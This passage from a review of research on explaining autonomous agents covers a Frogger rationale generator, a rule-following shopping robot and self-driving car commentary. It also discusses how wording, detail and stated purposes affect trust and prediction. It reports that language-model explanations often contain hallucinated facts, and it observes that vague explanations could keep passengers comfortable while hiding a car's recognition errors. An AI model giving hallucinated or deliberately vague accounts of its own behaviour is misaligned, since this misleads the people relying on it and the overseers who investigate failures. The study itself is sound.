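When the students compared explanations in pairs, their preferences did not match how useful the explanations had been for prediction. They liked the example-based text about as much as the path-based text, though it was worse for prediction, and they preferred the expert's text to the path-based text, though the two had been about equally useful. In interviews, some admitted that an example-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but said they liked it as much or more because it could have been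 true of another agent.

An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,106 such choices from 40 people, who could also see what the agent did next. They preferred the path-based text to the example-based text and the template, and did not prefer the expert's text to the path-based text. The two studies' results differ on two of the three comparisons, so preference seems to be an inconsistent guide even for one task and one method.

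About half of the example-based explanations in the 2023 study contained a hallucinated fact or piece of reasoning, but this made no significant difference to people's choices. In the 2025 study, hallucinations affected people's preferences only in the comparison with the template, and real hallucinations had no significant effect on prediction. This is plausible, because a false remark about a distant room need not stop anyone from guessing that the agent will go east. The remark matters more to someone who acts on it, such as a rescuer who goes to that room.

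### Reasons learned from players' spoken thoughts

People can feel that they understand an agent after reading text that has little to do with it. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) extended the earlier work on rationalising moves in Frogger. Sixty people played the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain it aloud. Speech recognition transcribed the explanations, and the players could correct the text. The researchers used the more than 2,000 resulting pairs of moves and reasons to train a network to write a reason for any move.

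One version of the system received only the 7 × 7 block of squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For a move to the right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second version's explanation was that being nearer the centre gave more time to react.

In a study with 128 people, both versions scored better than reasons picked at random from the players' recordings, but worse than the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. The whole-board version gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version. They also preferred the whole-board version, by similar margins, for a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected. Many thought it showed planning and foresight.

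The moves in the videos came from human players, and both versions explained the same moves. The impression of foresight came from how much of the board the text network received, so it wasn't evidence that the player had planned ahead. One participant judged whether a reason aided understanding by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" That is a good test of whether an explanation is familiar, but a faithful explanation of an agent that plays unlike a person would fail it, even though readers most need explanations for such agents.

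### Turning formal rules into English

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, started from a robot whose reasons were available in exact form. A simulated robot goes shopping for a person who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule against stealing and a less important rule about bringing home what the person wants. The rule against stealing looks like this:

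$$\langle o\rangle.\;\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave}\wedge\text{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\text{bought}(o)).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The $\langle o\rangle$ at the front means each stolen object adds to the penalty. To turn the formula into English, the program moves the outer "not" to the front and makes the action, "leave", the main verb. It then attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which". The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought."

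Translating an agent's rules into plain language can lose some of their meaning. One rule tells the robot to leave with as many of the objects as possible, but the program translates this as having to leave "while holding everything". Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simpler wording because they thought a phrase about quantity would make the sentences needlessly complex. When the robot comes home with only the glasses, it reports that it broke the rule, and a reader could easily think it had failed, even though it bought as much as it could afford.

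The program is also limited to rules that consist of "always" or "eventually" followed by conditions joined with "and". It can't translate rules that use "or" or "until", such as "Stay stopped until the pedestrian has crossed". Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in their language has a coherent English equivalent.

In one study, 89 people read conversations with the robot. One group read the program's full answers, another read vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and a third read answers that translated the formulas almost word for word. The group that read the full answers found them easier to understand than the other groups found theirs, and agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot made decisions. They also reported more trust than the group that read the near-literal translations. The difference in trust between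 the groups that read full and vague answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

This robot chooses its actions by comparing broken rules, so its answers can be faithful. But participants in the study didn't have to predict what it would do on its next shopping trip, and the trust score measured the trust they reported, not whether they would notice the robot's mistakes.

### One rule in three wordings

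Suppose a program has mined the rule "if a pedestrian is within 10 metres, stop" from a car's records. A pedestrian came within 10 metres on 180 separate occasions, and the car stopped on 150 of them. On 24 of the other 30, there was a railing between the pedestrian and the road. The last six have no known explanation. A passenger might hear any of these:

- **Short:** "This car stops for pedestrians."
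- **Exact:** "This car stops when a pedestrian is within 10 metres, unless there's a railing in between. It has done so on 150 of 156 occasions."
- **With a purpose:** "This car usually stops when someone is close, so that they can cross safely."

| Version | Threshold | Exception | Frequency | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Exact | 10 metres | Railing | 150 of 156 | None |
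| With a purpose | "Close" | Dropped | "Usually" | Added |

The short version is easy to remember, and a passenger who relied on it would correctly predict what the car would do on 150 of the 180 occasions (83 per cent). But the passenger would expect the car to stop for a person 30 metres away, which the rule doesn't require, and might panic when it drove past someone behind a railing.

Adding the exception raises correct predictions to 174 of 180, or 97 per cent. An engineer could also spot a possible danger from the threshold in the exact version, but not from the short one. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs nearly 14 metres to stop, so starting to brake at 10 metres would be too late. However, the exact version is longer and includes a distance that few people can judge from a car seat. "150 of 156" may also sound reassuring, although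 it means that the car drove on six times with someone close and no railing in the way.

The version that gives a purpose sounds most like a human driver. If the purpose is right, it also helps in situations the record doesn't cover, such as a person pushing a bicycle across the road. But the record shows only when the car stopped, not why. If the car stops just as readily for someone waiting for a bus, the purpose is false, and a passenger who believed it will be puzzled. "Usually" is vague, because it could mean 83 or 96 per cent.

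Choosing a version of an explanation means deciding which rule to mention, how much detail to give, which alternative to compare, whether to state a purpose and how to express doubt. No current method makes these decisions reliably.

### Which rule, and compared with what?

A car at a junction may satisfy several rules at once. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) studied how an expert chooses among them. Their work was part of Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), a British project on self-driving cars that can explain their decisions. They recorded a driving instructor thinking aloud on London streets and analysed three hours of video, which included 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

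The instructor usually said what he saw, then said what he planned to do, then made general remarks once the car was moving steadily. When there was a lot to see, he mentioned only what he found most relevant. For each road user, he gave its type, what it was doing and where it was.

The researchers built a system that imitates this style. It uses a set of decision trees to predict the car's action and calculates Shapley values to rank the conditions behind that prediction. It names the highest-ranked condition and adds others only if they score nearly as high. In one example, the car stopped behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, and the system mentioned only the light. That is sensible for a passenger, who learns roughly how long the wait will last. But the researchers chose the 50 per cent cut-off for including another condition themselves, and the vehicle in front alone could have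 made the car stop.

Twenty drivers rated explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of them judged an explanation of a stop fully correct, compared with about two for a move into the right-hand lane. The records contained few lane changes, and the trees sometimes failed to recognise them, so better wording could not have fixed those explanations.

Some evidence suggests that people notice how a system selects its reasons. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), viewers of simulated driving clips preferred reasons chosen by causal analysis to those chosen by rules of thumb, even though every explanation used the same sentence template. The researchers found no clear link between these preferences and people's backgrounds. They did not ask viewers to predict the car's actions, so the study can't show whether the preferred reasons were more useful.

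The right reason also depends on the alternative the passenger has in mind. "Why did you stop?" might mean "instead of slowing down" or "instead of going round". The London instructor often supplied the comparison himself, explaining, for instance, that going round a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the SAX system picks the nearest branch of its decision tree that leads to a different action. That branch depends on how the tree was built, so it may have nothing to do with what puzzled the passenger.

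Letting people ask questions seems more promising. In the shopping example, the user names the alternative by asking why the robot didn't leave with everything, and the robot compares the two outcomes. In a small part of their 2023 work, Zhang and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to question a language model about each explanation. People found this helpful when the agent explored rooms before clearing rubble, which they hadn't expected, but not when it cleared the rubble first. A system could save longer explanations for surprising actions, if it could predict which actions each person would find surprising.

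### How much detail?

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) varied the level of detail in a car's explanations, using a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each of 39 people took three rides of about four minutes, during which the car announced what was ahead and why it was acting. On one ride the wording was vague. The car called pedestrians "road users", anything from a bicycle to a van a "vehicle", and traffic lights a "traffic sign", without giving their colour. On the other two rides the wording was specific enough to reveal errors in what the car had recognised. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

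Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7:

| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. The paper's summary also says that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the averages of 4.89 and 4.93 were not significantly different.

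Passengers were calm on the ride with vague explanations, but their trust was not justified, because the wording would have been the same whether the car misidentified one object in twenty or half of them. Passengers who heard the car call a pedestrian a cyclist had a reason to worry, even though the researchers had made sure the mistake was harmless. An operator could use vague wording to keep people comfortable in a car with poor vision, and this would look like a success in passengers' ratings.

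Other readers may need the details that make a passenger anxious. The University of York, a partner in the programme that supported SAX, gives the example of a fatal crash in which a self-driving car did not recognise a pedestrian. Developers would need information to find the cause, and regulators would need evidence for their investigation. An explanation such as "Stopping for a road user" would not show either group that the car had mislabelled an object.

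One solution is to write a different version for each kind of reader. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga trained a language model to explain a simulated robot's navigation failures from its log messages, then used GPT-4o to rewrite each explanation at three lengths for experts and three for non-experts. A panel of three language models judged the rewritten versions better suited to their intended readers than the originals.

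But the only people in the study were 17 roboticists, who compared just the medium-length expert version with the original. No one without training read the non-expert explanations. A language-model judge may disagree with people about what makes a good explanation, as the results for AXIS and other systems showed, so its approval of a "non-expert" version is weak evidence that a passenger could use it.

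### Whether to state a purpose

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* reports that the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy 382 raters found an explanation was how strongly it seemed to refer to a purpose. The paper also argues that purposes are useful in practice because they stay true when circumstances change. A driver who intends to get home will take another route if the usual one is closed, so someone who knows the intention can predict the detour.

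Raters did not have to predict anything, though. The paper cites earlier experiments in which explanations like "if this had been different, the result would have changed" were better for prediction. One used a program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive, but that program followed a simple rule, so the advantage may not carry over to a car in traffic.

A counterfactual can give either a cause or a reason for an action, depending on its form. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives a cause, so it needs evidence of how the policy chose the action. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" doesn't need that evidence, but it gives a reason for stopping and so suggests a purpose. A language model that confuses the two forms could turn a prediction about a collision into a claim about what the car was trying to do.

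It seems safest to state a purpose only when the agent's software represents one. The shopping robot compares its options against explicit rules, so there is good evidence for the purpose it gives. For a network that maps camera images to a path, a stated purpose such as "so that they can cross safely" is usually a guess.

### Doubt, and advice that sounds right

A careful explanation would include how uncertain it is, but "probably" is ambiguous. It might mean that the car isn't sure the object was a pedestrian, that it doesn't always stop for pedestrians, or that something else may have caused this stop. The figure of 150 in 156 measures only how often the car stops, so it doesn't imply a 96 per cent chance that the pedestrian caused the latest stop.

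The SAX system for driving commentary attaches a number to its explanations. Each path through a decision tree ends in a group of similar training examples. If a share $p_i$ of that group has action $i$, the uncertainty is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The uncertainty $S$ is 0 if every example in the group has the same action, and 1 if the group is split evenly between two actions. In the tests by Omeiza and colleagues, explanations with low uncertainty were closer to the reference text for stops and moves into the right-hand lane, but further from it for moving ahead and moves into the left-hand lane. One explanation with an uncertainty of 0 oddly said that the car was moving left because it planned to move right next. $S$ measures how consistently the tree's examples led to one action, not whether the stated reason is right.

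A good warning helps only if people act on it. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. They asked people to direct a car through a simulated city while a digital assistant suggested a turn at each junction and explained it. About 30 per cent of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave a flawed explanation. The researchers had taught participants to spot the flaws, such as a mention of the weather.

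A first study tested sentences, decision trees and highlighted images as explanations with 30 people. On average, participants preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them, but individuals did not always perform best with the format they preferred. In a second study, people made fewer mistakes when the system chose formats by balancing what they liked against what helped them than when it chose by preference alone.

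The task was easier than most real ones because a particular word signalled bad advice. A mention of the weather is easy to notice in a sentence, which may be why sentences did better here than in the motorway experiment. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand. A language model's mistakes have no agreed warning sign, and Zhang and colleagues found that people struggled to spot them. Silva and colleagues cite earlier research in which just showing an explanation made people more likely to follow bad advice. A passenger deciding whether to take the wheel could therefore be worse off with a fluent explanation than with no explanation.

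### Showing the rule itself

Showing people the rule itself, instead of rewriting it, keeps the threshold and the exceptions, adds no invented purpose and lets anyone compare the rule with what the car does. The motorway experiment offers some support for this approach, since people predicted the car's behaviour better from the drawn tree than from text, at least on the researchers' overall estimate.

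Other results suggest the opposite. In the search-and-rescue study, students made better predictions from the language model's shorter account than from the template, which gave every condition on the decision path. In the shopping study, people who read near-literal formulas felt they understood less. In the motorway experiment, people found program code harder to use than any other format, and one participant called it "functionally useless".

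These results are easier to reconcile if length and layout matter more than whether the rule is in its original form. A small diagram shows which conditions are alternatives and where each one leads, so a reader can skip the branches that don't apply. A list of 32 conditions doesn't help in this way, and neither do the explanations with 15 or more conditions that rule mining can produce. The two experiments also tested different things, because the drawn tree described the whole policy while the template covered a single decision.

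For the pedestrian rule, a car could speak the short version and show the exact one on a screen, including the railing and the six unexplained cases. None of these studies tested that combination. A useful test would focus on cases where the wordings lead to different predictions, such as a pedestrian 12 metres away, one 8 metres away behind a railing, and one waiting for a bus. Passengers would predict the car's action before seeing it, and some explanations should be wrong, to show which passengers notice.
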